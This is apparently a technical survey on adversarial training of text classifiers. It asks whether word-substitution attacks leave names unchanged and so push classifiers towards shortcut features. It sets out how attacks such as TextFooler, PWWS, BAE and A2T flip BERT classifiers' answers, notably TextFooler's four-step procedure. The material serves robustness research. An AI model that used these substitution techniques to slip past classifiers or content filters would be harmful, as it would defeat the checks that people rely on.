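# Shortcut features learned by text classifiers under adversarial training

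## Adversarial training and shortcuts in text classification

Text classification assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not for an email, or one of four topics for a news item. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they have two well-known weaknesses. The first is that swapping a word for a near-synonym can change the classifier's answer even though a human reader would see no difference. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on the most damaging rewordings the trainer can find. The second weakness is that classifiers can depend on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. A classifier that depends on a shortcut makes mistakes when the cue no longer correlates with the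 label.

Researchers have mostly studied adversarial training and shortcuts separately, but the two may be connected. Adversarial training alters some words but not others, such as the names of people and films. A classifier might therefore learn to rely more on the unaltered words.

### From a review to a label

Take the positively labeled review "Halvorsen has made a perfect thriller," where Halvorsen is an invented director. The word "perfect" makes the review positive, not the director's name. But suppose that nine in ten training reviews mentioning Halvorsen happen to be positive.

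The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an unusual surname may become two or three pieces). It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers learned during training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, components called attention heads then carry information between positions in the text, and other components transform the numbers at each position. Finally, the classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities.

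A name can influence a classifier's prediction with little contribution from the surrounding words. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced this process in GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they had trained on film reviews in which certain actors' names were associated with one label. Early layers retrieved information about the name at the name's own position. A few attention heads in later layers then used that information to shift the prediction towards a label.

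If the positive score for the Halvorsen review is 2.2 higher than the negative one, the probability of "positive" is about 90%. Training measures the error with a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which gives a loss of about 0.11 here. It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is the same whether the 90% came from "perfect" or from "Halvorsen".

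### How a word substitution attack works

A word substitution attack searches for replacements for individual words that change a classifier's answer but are meant to preserve the text's meaning. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the classifier rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

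That example came from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built from four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. It ranks the words by this drop and discards stop words such as "the".
2. **List replacements.** For the top-ranked word it collects up to 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors whose makers had pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
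3. **Filter them.** It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech, and only if a separate network rates the new sentence as close enough in meaning to the old one.
4. **Search for a flip.** If any remaining candidate changes the answer, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

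On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, this procedure cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

Such replacements may not preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word as used in its sentence, while 75.4% matched some other sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". An automatic tool guessed each word's sense, so the exact shares are uncertain, but tagging errors alone can't explain so large a gap. This affects training as well as testing, because a classifier trained to give the same answer after a bad swap learns to ignore a real difference in meaning.

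### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work uses. They worked on images. For text it becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a text, y its label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the loss, and B(x) the set of permitted versions of x. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the version with the highest loss. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average.

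*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines B(x) using a substitution set for each word, which contains the word itself and its allowed replacements. Suppose that "perfect" may become "spotless" or "flawless", that "made" may become "produced", and that no other word in the Halvorsen review may change. The review then has 3 × 2 = 6 permitted versions. If the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of only 30% for a version with "spotless", the loss for that version is about 1.20, which training tries to reduce. "Perfect" and "made" belong to the attacked vocabulary, but "Halvorsen" is an uncovered token, meaning that the training attack never changes it, so it appears in all six versions.

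Six versions are easy to check, but Jia and colleagues calculated that the median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted versions, too many to check individually. Every practical method therefore approximates the maximum.

### Four ways to approximate the maximum

The simplest approach is to add altered examples to the training data. The trainer can generate them by attacking an already trained classifier or by drawing permitted replacements at random. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each IMDB review. Their convolutional network (an older design than the transformer) went from 7.9% to 35.2% accuracy under attack. Random copies cover very little of B(x), and a fixed set of attacked copies reflects the weaknesses of the classifier that the trainer attacked rather than the one being trained.

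Generating new attacks during training addresses that second problem. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained a classifier for one pass over the ordinary data and then for three more passes with attacks. Before each of those three passes, they attacked the current classifier until they had new adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set. To reduce the computation this required, they built an attack called A2T, which ranks all the words by importance from a single gradient calculation (a gradient measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input) instead of deleting them one at a time.

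Interval methods bound the loss over all permitted versions of a text instead of searching for the worst one. For each word, Jia and colleagues drew the smallest box in embedding space that contained all its permitted replacements. They then calculated how far the output of each layer could move if the inputs stayed inside their boxes. This gave them an upper limit on the loss, and they trained the network to minimise a weighted sum of this limit and the ordinary loss. If the limit is low enough, no permitted version can change the answer, even one that an attack would miss. Their convolutional network reached 75.0% accuracy under attack, with a guarantee for 74.2% of the test reviews. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) presents a parallel method that also covers single-character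 changes.

The remaining family changes the embeddings directly, without choosing replacement words. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) shifted the embeddings of a whole review a small distance in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The method was meant to make classifiers smoother and better on ordinary text. It was not intended as a defence, because the shifted embeddings correspond to no actual words. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews cut the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used synonyms to limit the shifts, letting each embedding move only within the convex hull of its permitted replacements, which is the set of their weighted averages. For one recurrent network on IMDB, accuracy under attack was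 20.1% with Miyato's kind of shift, 64.7% with boxes and 79.0% with convex hulls.

The methods treat the name "Halvorsen" differently. A word with no permitted substitutes has a box of zero width and a convex hull of a single point, so it stays fixed throughout training. It also stays fixed when the trainer adds or generates examples with an attack that has no replacement for it. Miyato's shift moves every token in the review, and it makes the largest changes to the tokens to which the loss is most sensitive. If the classifier depends heavily on "Halvorsen", a large share of the shift falls on that name. The worry about uncovered names therefore applies to training with substitution sets, but not necessarily to other forms of adversarial training.

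Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, raise a practical objection to substitution sets, which is that a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. They compared defences that had no access to the attacker's synonym list. On news articles, adding attacked examples to the training data raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 19.1% to 38.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

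### Core features, shortcuts and reliance

A core feature is a part of the text that determines the label, like "perfect" in the Halvorsen review. A shortcut feature, like the director's name, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) report in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that researchers commonly define a spurious feature as one that does not causally affect the label. Other definitions use a measurable test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its weight shrinks sharply or changes sign when one dataset is left out of training.

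A classifier does not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. Its reliance on a feature is how much its answer changes when someone removes, replaces or reverses that feature. For the Halvorsen review, one could replace the director's surname with an unfamiliar one and measure how far the probability of "positive" drops.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show why it matters to distinguish cues that predict a label from cues a classifier uses. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but that alone doesn't show whether a trained classifier uses the word. They had a language model edit out such cues while keeping the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's answer. Of ten cues that predicted a label, BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on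 only six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no cue in use. This is mildly reassuring for film reviews, but the search covers only patterns common enough to pass a statistical test, so it could easily miss a cue as rare as a single director's name.

What a classifier relies on depends partly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a rule that judges film reviews by their opinion words might fit the data perfectly, but so might a rule that also gives a little weight to the director's name. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, note that classifiers trained in the ordinary way often exploit cues such as markers of dialect. A different training objective can change which rule is preferred. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*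 (2025) describes classifiers that learn how probable the whole text is under each label, instead of learning to predict the label directly from the text. They had the best accuracy on all five of the study's shifted test sets, but on only three of the five ordinary ones. Adversarial training also changes the objective, so it too could change which rule a classifier learns.

### Three measures of accuracy

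Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples, drawn from the same source as the training data, that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right no matter which of the allowed changes an attacker makes. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for long texts. Accuracy against an actual attack gives an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed more often, and interval methods give a lower limit.

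Accuracy under distribution shift, where later data differ from the training data, is a separate measure. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, treats adversarial examples as one of several kinds of shift. That is a reasonable definition, but the shift that matters for shortcuts is a change in the relationship between the shortcut and the label. Suppose that Halvorsen's next film is a failure and reviewers write "Halvorsen has made a tedious thriller." The opinion words still determine the label, but a classifier that relies on the name would predict the wrong one. An attack that leaves names unchanged cannot produce this example from the training reviews.

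Yoo and Qi tested the same BERT classifiers on clean text, under their own attack, and on Yelp reviews, which come from another domain.

| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.97% | 42.9% | 92.13% |
| IMDB | Adversarial (A2T) | 94.49% | 12.7% | 92.50% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary | 85.40% | 20.9% | 90.60% |
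| Rotten Tomatoes | Adversarial (A2T) | 85.61% | 13.2% | 88.45% |

Adversarial training on IMDB reviews improved resistance to attack, clean accuracy and accuracy on Yelp. With the much shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, fewer attacks succeeded, but clean accuracy barely changed (by about two reviews in a test set of 1,000) and accuracy on Yelp fell by about two points. Resistance to attack is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other datasets. Yoo and Qi did not measure reliance on names, so the fall on Yelp cannot be attributed to it. The IMDB result does not rule out reliance on names either, because film directors seldom appear in restaurant reviews, and testing on Yelp therefore mostly removes that shortcut rather than reversing it.

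### The hypothesis

The suspicion about adversarial training and names is a chain of three claims:

1. Some tokens that predict the label in the training data are uncovered.
2. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely on those tokens more than ordinary training on the same data would.
3. When a distribution shift changes how those tokens go with the label, the added reliance lowers accuracy.

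The first claim is about word lists and data, so one can check it without training a classifier. Jia and colleagues found no permitted replacement for 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, although a word without replacements matters here only if it also predicts the label. Testing the second claim requires comparing two classifiers that differ only in how they were trained, and directly measuring how much each relies on such words. This claim could well be false, because adversarial training might make a classifier less dependent on any single word, including names. Testing the third requires data in which the association has weakened or reversed, because even a classifier that relies heavily on "Halvorsen" will perform well while Halvorsen keeps making good films.

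No published experiment on text appears to follow the same classifiers through all three steps.

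## Which words the attacks leave unchanged

Whether a name stays unchanged during adversarial training depends on the attack. An attack leaves a word unchanged if a rule protects the word or if the attack finds no acceptable replacement. Readers can learn much of this from the published descriptions of the attacks, but not whether the unchanged words also predict the label.

### Neighbours in a synonym space

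Like TextFooler, many attacks take a word's replacements from its neighbours in a synonym space (or counter-fitted space). *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) took a word's eight nearest neighbours, dropped any beyond a set distance, and kept the four that a language model rated as the best fit for the sentence. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts, then searched for replacements that changed the classifier's answer.

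The algorithm randomly picks words to alter, with a probability proportional to each word's number of close neighbours. It therefore never picks a word without neighbours, such as a name too rare to have a vector. It also skips common articles and prepositions. In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters" but kept the name of the actor Leslie Nielsen, and the classifier then labelled the review positive.

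In this attack, replacing one word could change which replacements were available for the next, and a single word could be replaced several times in succession. Jia and colleagues prevented both by fixing each word's substitution set in advance and allowing one replacement per word. Each set contained the word itself and up to eight neighbours. They applied the language model filter only during testing, so training covered every neighbour, including ones that fit the sentence badly.

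Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 51% have at least one neighbour. This percentage counts each word once, however often it appears in the reviews. The median review has 10^31 permitted versions. Since each word has at most nine options, at least 33 words in such a review can change. Neither figure measures how many of the words that cannot change are names.

Jia and colleagues reasoned that because the attack cannot change any word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, training would strongly encourage the classifier to base its predictions on such words. The classifier would then have excellent robust accuracy without being robust in any useful sense. To prevent this, they deleted all those words from the reviews before passing them to the classifier. They did not measure what would have happened without the deletion, so their prediction is expert judgment rather than a finding. The deletion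 also solved only part of the problem, because vocabulary words without neighbours remained in the text and the attack could not change those either.

### The words that TextFooler protects

TextFooler has no rule about names. According to Jin and colleagues, a neighbour qualifies as a candidate replacement if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original word's (how closely the two point in the same direction) is above 0.7. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, uses 0.5 because its developers found that value in TextFooler's released code. The lower threshold gives more words a replacement, so the two versions can leave different words unchanged.

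TextFooler's list of stop words includes "not", "no", "never", "nothing" and "but". Such words often help determine whether a review is positive, so the words the attack leaves unchanged can include core features as well as shortcuts. The list also protects at least one known shortcut that is not a name, the word "never" in MNLI sentence pairs. In such pairs, TextFooler changes only the second sentence.

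### PWWS and its swap for names

Unlike most early attacks, PWWS can replace names. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) supplemented the WordNet synonyms for each named entity with the most frequent entity of the same type that never appeared in texts with the correct label. PWWS skips any word that has no candidate replacements.

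For the positive Halvorsen review, the extra candidate would be the most frequently mentioned person who never appears in a positive review. If the classifier has learned anything about that name, it is probably an association with negative reviews. The swap therefore directly tests whether the classifier depends on who made the film, but the test is narrow because every person named in a positive review gets the same extra candidate. The rule seems to extend to numbers as well. In one example, PWWS changed a network's answer from negative to positive just by replacing a score of 1/10 with 1/7.

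TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves out the swap for names because it requires the full dataset and the correct labels in advance. It also adds a rule protecting stop words. In this version, a name can change only if WordNet lists a synonym for it. Readers therefore can't tell whether names changed during training on PWWS examples unless they know which version was used.

### Attacks that use language models

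BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT to suggest words for a given position in the text. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT-Attack takes 48 suggestions as candidates and BAE takes 50. Both attacks then compare the altered text with the original using a sentence similarity score, and BAE's threshold is far stricter. Neither requires the new word to be similar to the old one.

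BERT can generate a replacement for any position, so a rare word can have candidates even if it has no neighbours in a synonym space. Names can change too, sometimes badly. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), BAE turns the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died".

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, LLM-Attack, to avoid such damage. It prompts a large language model for 15 synonyms that suit the sentence. The attack skips pronouns and every word in the names of people, places and companies, which separate software identifies. On IMDB, LLM-Attack succeeded against a BERT classifier in 53.7% of attempts. When they imposed the same restrictions on older attacks, TextFooler's success rate fell from 98.7% to 76.0% and BAE's from 67.5% to 36.4%. The restrictions included tighter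 similarity limits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of protecting names.

### Why designers exclude names

Attacks that exclude names do so because changing a name can change what the text means. The designers of these attacks disagree about how much this matters. Ren and colleagues considered the change slight and pointed out that the sentence stays grammatical, but Wang and colleagues argued that changing names is likely to alter the meaning and make the attack easy to notice.

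Whether an attack should be allowed to change names depends on the task. Replacing Halvorsen with another director makes a film review false, but the review is still positive. In news classification, replacing a football club with a bank could change the correct topic, even though both are organisations. A rule against changing any names makes sense for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. In training, however, the rule also covers names that have no bearing on the label, so the classifier never has to learn to give the same answer when only the name in a review changes.

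### Attacks that change names by accident

Attacks without a rule protecting names sometimes change them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm that hides a word, estimates from up to four words on either side what kind of word belongs there, and selects candidate replacements whose vectors are near that estimate. It can change any word except stop words. The paper compares GAversary with BAE and with A2T, the attack Yoo and Qi built for adversarial training.

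All three attacks replaced proper nouns, for example changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities. Singh and colleagues explain that names used in similar ways have similar vectors even though they are not interchangeable. They call these replacements a possible flaw and suggest preventing them with software that recognises names. This would make the attacks more faithful to the original text, but it would also leave more names unchanged in adversarial training.

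Singh and colleagues did not count how often names changed, and their printed examples are mixed. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item. In a sentence about the film director M. Night Shyamalan, all three attacks changed "mr" but kept the surname. An attack stops once the classifier's answer changes, so it may have been able to replace a name that it left unchanged. Still, a well-known city is more likely to have close neighbours than an unusual surname, and the hypothesis is about words like the surname.

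| Attack | Source of replacements | Can names change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack (2018) | Eight neighbours in a synonym space, filtered by a language model | Only if they have close neighbours |
| Fixed neighbour sets (2019) | Up to eight neighbours in the same kind of space | Only if they have close neighbours |
| TextFooler (2019) | Up to 50 neighbours in the same kind of space | Only if they have close neighbours |
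| PWWS (2019), original | WordNet, plus one entity of the same type | Yes, by design |
| PWWS in TextAttack | WordNet | Only if WordNet lists a synonym |
| BERT-Attack and BAE (2020) | Suggestions from BERT | Yes |
| A2T (2021) | Neighbours in a synonym space | Yes, if they have close neighbours |
| LLM-Attack (2023) | Synonyms from a large language model | No, by design |
| GAversary (2026) | Words that fit the surrounding text | Yes |

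The assumption that adversarial training leaves names unchanged therefore holds for only some attacks. For the attacks based on neighbours, it probably holds for only some of the names in a text. None of these papers reports how many of the names that predict a label stayed fixed, a count that the first claim of the hypothesis requires.

### Training that moves every embedding

Training that shifts embeddings needs no substitution sets. Miyato and colleagues did not intend it as a defence, but Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, use it as one. They add a perturbation δ to the embeddings of the whole text:

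$$\delta = \delta^0 + \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at the starting point δ⁰, and ε sets the step length. The starting point is a small random shift in the same direction as the perturbation from the previous pass over that text. Yang and colleagues found that directions changed little between passes, so this shift already pointed roughly the right way. They also found that a single step pointed in nearly the same direction as several smaller ones. Taking only one step let them train for 30 passes in the time an older five-step method needed for 10.

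The adversarially trained BERT classifier had 95.0% clean accuracy on IMDB, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised its accuracy from 24.5% to 70.8% under TextFooler and from 20.3% to 55.1% under BERT-Attack, although the training used no synonym list.

As with Miyato's method, the shift applies to names as well as other words. But all the words in a review share one step of length ε, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.2. If the step spread evenly over 268 words, the average length of an IMDB review, each embedding would move by only about 0.012. Even if a director's name took most of the step, the shift would be small and not equivalent to replacing the name with another director's. Yang and colleagues did not test whether their classifier relied less on names.

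### When the replacements change the meaning

Leaving names unchanged would matter less if the attacks replaced other words well, because the opinion words would then remain reliable too. Human judges have mostly found the replacements poor. Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 replacements from each of four attacks, with the surrounding text, and asked them to rate whether each one preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

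| Attack | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most successful attacks change several words, and one bad replacement is enough to change the text's meaning. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks contained at least one replacement that failed to preserve meaning. They assumed that the replacements in a text are independent, which is not true, but the ratings are low enough that a better calculation would probably reach a similar conclusion.

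An automatic analysis by Chiang and Lee suggests why the ratings are so low. Among 30 neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted space, they found an average of only 0.22 synonyms that matched the word's sense in the sentence. The figure for BERT's suggestions was 0.14 or lower. These counts are strict because they include only synonyms listed in WordNet, which omits many acceptable near-synonyms.

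Earlier studies had been more favourable. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Ren and colleagues found that human accuracy on IMDB reviews fell by only five points after their attack. Hauser and colleagues think that people who compare two long documents overlook small changes. The earlier studies also measured whether people could still label the text correctly, and a review can lose its exact meaning and still be recognisably negative.

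For training, it matters most whether the text still fits its original label after the attack. In one example from Jia and colleagues, the attack changes "the worst writing" to "the toughest writing" and "bad" to "wicked", but leaves the names Paul Giamatti, Rachel Weisz and Miranda Richardson unchanged. A classifier trained on such texts has to predict "negative" with weaker evidence from the opinion words. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the BAE attack reversed the opinion by changing "this silly film" to "this wonderful film". A classifier trained on that text with its original label would have to predict the label from something else in the text, possibly a name.

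The available accuracy figures neither confirm nor refute this inference. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on original texts and copies with randomly replaced words, favouring less similar replacements. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. The classifier clearly still had enough evidence in unaltered reviews, but one cannot tell from clean accuracy whether that evidence came from opinion words or from names.

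The network that Jia and colleagues trained lost clean accuracy and classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly. They suspected that the many permitted changes acted as noise, or that their bounds were too loose. If the words the attack could not change had been a good substitute for the opinion words, the network should have fitted its training data better.

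## Theory of why weight moves to unattacked words

A small calculation shows how adversarial training could make a classifier rely more on names. Suppose every film review contains one opinion word and one director's name. The opinion word agrees with the label in 90% of reviews and the name does in 80%, independently of each other. The attacker can reverse the opinion word in a share q of the reviews but cannot change the name.

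A classifier that follows the opinion word is right only when the word agrees with the label and the attacker cannot reverse it, so its robust accuracy is 0.9(1 − q), where q is the fraction of reviews in which the attacker can reverse the word. A classifier that follows the name has a robust accuracy of 0.8 whatever the attacker does. Adversarial training therefore favours the name when q is above 1/9, or about 11%, even though the word predicts the label better in unaltered reviews.

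| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at q = 0.2 | Clean accuracy if names later agree in 50% of reviews | Clean accuracy if names later agree in 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the opinion word | 90% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the name | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A classifier can also combine the two cues. To get the best probabilities, it should give each cue a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the cue agrees with the label, which is 2.20 for the word and 1.39 for the name. If both cues are positive, the probability of "positive" is then 97%, and reversing the name lowers it to 69%. Under attack at q = 0.2, the word agrees with the label in only 72% of reviews, so training lowers its weight to 0.94 and leaves the name's weight unchanged. Reversing the name now lowers the probability from 91% to 39%, which changes the classifier's answer. The effect of reversing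 the name has nearly doubled, from 28 to 52 percentage points. Once q reaches 4/9, the word agrees with the label in only half of reviews under attack, and its weight falls to zero.

The size of q depends on the replacements. If "perfect" could become only "flawless" or "spotless", a network could learn that all three words are positive and lose nothing to the attack, so q would be zero and training would give names no advantage. A replacement counts towards q only if it destroys the evidence even for a classifier that knows its synonyms, as when BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film". Hauser and colleagues found that bad replacements are common but did not determine how often they reverse an opinion, so q cannot be calculated from their ratings.

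### Names that predict a label by chance

A director's name can agree with the label because some directors make better films than others, but a rare name can also agree with it by chance. Suppose that half of all training reviews are positive and that a name with no real connection to the label appears in five reviews. All five have the same label with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so among 10,000 such names, about 625 would predict the label perfectly in the training data. About 3,750 would have at least four of their five reviews in one class, which is at least the 80% agreement in the worked example. Chance agreement this strong quickly becomes rarer as names become more common. Of 10,000 names that appear in ten reviews each, only about 20 would have all ten in one class.

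Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, turned this idea into a general theory. They consider words that are equally frequent in both classes in the long run, and count such a word as spurious if the logarithm of its frequency ratio in the actual training data exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of spurious words is at least

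$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

Here V is the number of uninformative words, p is an upper limit on each one's frequency, D is the number of words in the training data, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rarer words have a larger σ and so larger chance imbalances, and a larger vocabulary makes such imbalances more numerous. For rare names, the formula gives a very loose lower bound. If 10,000 names appear five times each, and a name counts as spurious when it appears at least four times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, the formula guarantees about 10 spurious names, whereas direct counting gives almost 1,900.

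Kuleshov and colleagues wanted to explain why attacks succeed. In their example, "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews, so an attacker can push a review's classification towards "positive" by replacing "certainly" with "definitely". On Yelp reviews, their attack cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements barely affected it. The theory requires that a trained classifier gives weight to spurious words. This is true by construction for Naive Bayes, a simple method that sets each word's weight from its frequencies in the two classes, but it is an assumption for neural networks.

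Adversarial training should correct a classifier's reliance on "definitely", because the attacker can replace it with "certainly" and vice versa. It doesn't correct reliance on a name that has no permitted replacements. The theory thus supports the hypothesis's first claim, that some tokens the attacker can't replace predict the label in the training data, but it doesn't explain what adversarial training does with those tokens.

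An ordinary test set can reveal the damage from names that predicted the label only by chance, because such a name will agree with the label in about half of any new reviews, even those from the same source. The damage is spread thinly, since 625 names with five reviews each account for at most 3,125 training reviews. A name with a real association keeps predicting the label on the ordinary test set and fails only after a distribution shift.

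The effect of a rare cue may depend on how strongly it registers with the classifier as well as how often it appears. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the two separately. Its model adds a fixed pattern to a share γ of the examples in one class and measures the pattern's strength by the length of its vector. The test examples come from the other class and have the same pattern added, which is equivalent to putting Halvorsen's name into negative reviews.

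### Robust features are not necessarily core features

Researchers often describe adversarial training as teaching a classifier to use robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the term a precise meaning. A feature is a function f that assigns a number to each input, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if its average agreement with the label is positive, and robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

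$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} y f(\tilde{x})\Big] > 0$$

In the worked example, the opinion word has a usefulness of 0.8, which falls to 0.8 − 1.8q under attack. The name has a usefulness of 0.6 with or without the attack. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, while adversarial training discourages using the non-robust ones.

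Both definitions depend only on correlation with the label and on the permitted changes. Neither mentions what determines the label. Whether a feature is robust and whether it is a core feature are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations occur in text:

| | The attack can change it | The attack cannot change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core feature | "perfect" | "not", which TextFooler protects |
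| Shortcut feature | "definitely", if it is more common in positive reviews by chance | "Halvorsen" |

Adversarial training discourages reliance on the word "definitely" but not on the name "Halvorsen". A test that averages over many shortcuts could therefore show an improvement even if reliance on names had increased.

The idea that robust features are the meaningful ones comes from work on images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that adversarial training makes image classifiers insensitive to small pixel changes, as people are, and that robust classifiers are therefore closer to human vision. The argument covers only the changes the attack makes, so it doesn't apply to names that the attack doesn't change.

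### How an attack penalises weights

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out the effect of adversarial training for a linear model with many features. The model predicts a number Y from a list of features X, which follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The true relationship is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W$$

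where W is random noise with variance σ_w² and the true weights θ^opt are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information once the core features are known. Given unlimited data, ordinary training would recover the true weights and ignore the spurious features entirely. If adversarial training gives them any weight, the attack must be the cause.

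The attacker may add a change δ to the features, provided that its size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the model's error on an unaltered example. After the attack the error is r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. Hölder's inequality limits the size of ⟨δ, θ⟩ to ε‖θ‖\*, where ‖θ‖\* is a measure of the size of the weights known as the dual norm. The attacker can always reach this limit and can choose the sign that makes the error larger, which gives

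$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big(r - \langle \delta, \theta \rangle\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

The remaining step is to average over the data. The error r is normally distributed with variance σ_θ² = (θ − θ^opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ^opt) + σ_w², so its average absolute size is c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Expanding the square, averaging and regrouping gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

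$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta\|_*\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$$

The formula now has a penalty on large weights in place of the attacker. The form of the penalty depends on how the attack is limited. For an ℓ1 attack, where the cap is on the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is on the largest absolute weight. For an ℓ2 attack, where the cap is on the Euclidean length of δ, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of θ. For an ℓ∞ attack, where the cap is on the change to each feature separately, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights.

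A simple case shows the consequences. Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always move together, so that a model can use either one, or both, and make the same predictions. The penalties per unit of ε are:

| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core only: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split equally: (½, ½) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
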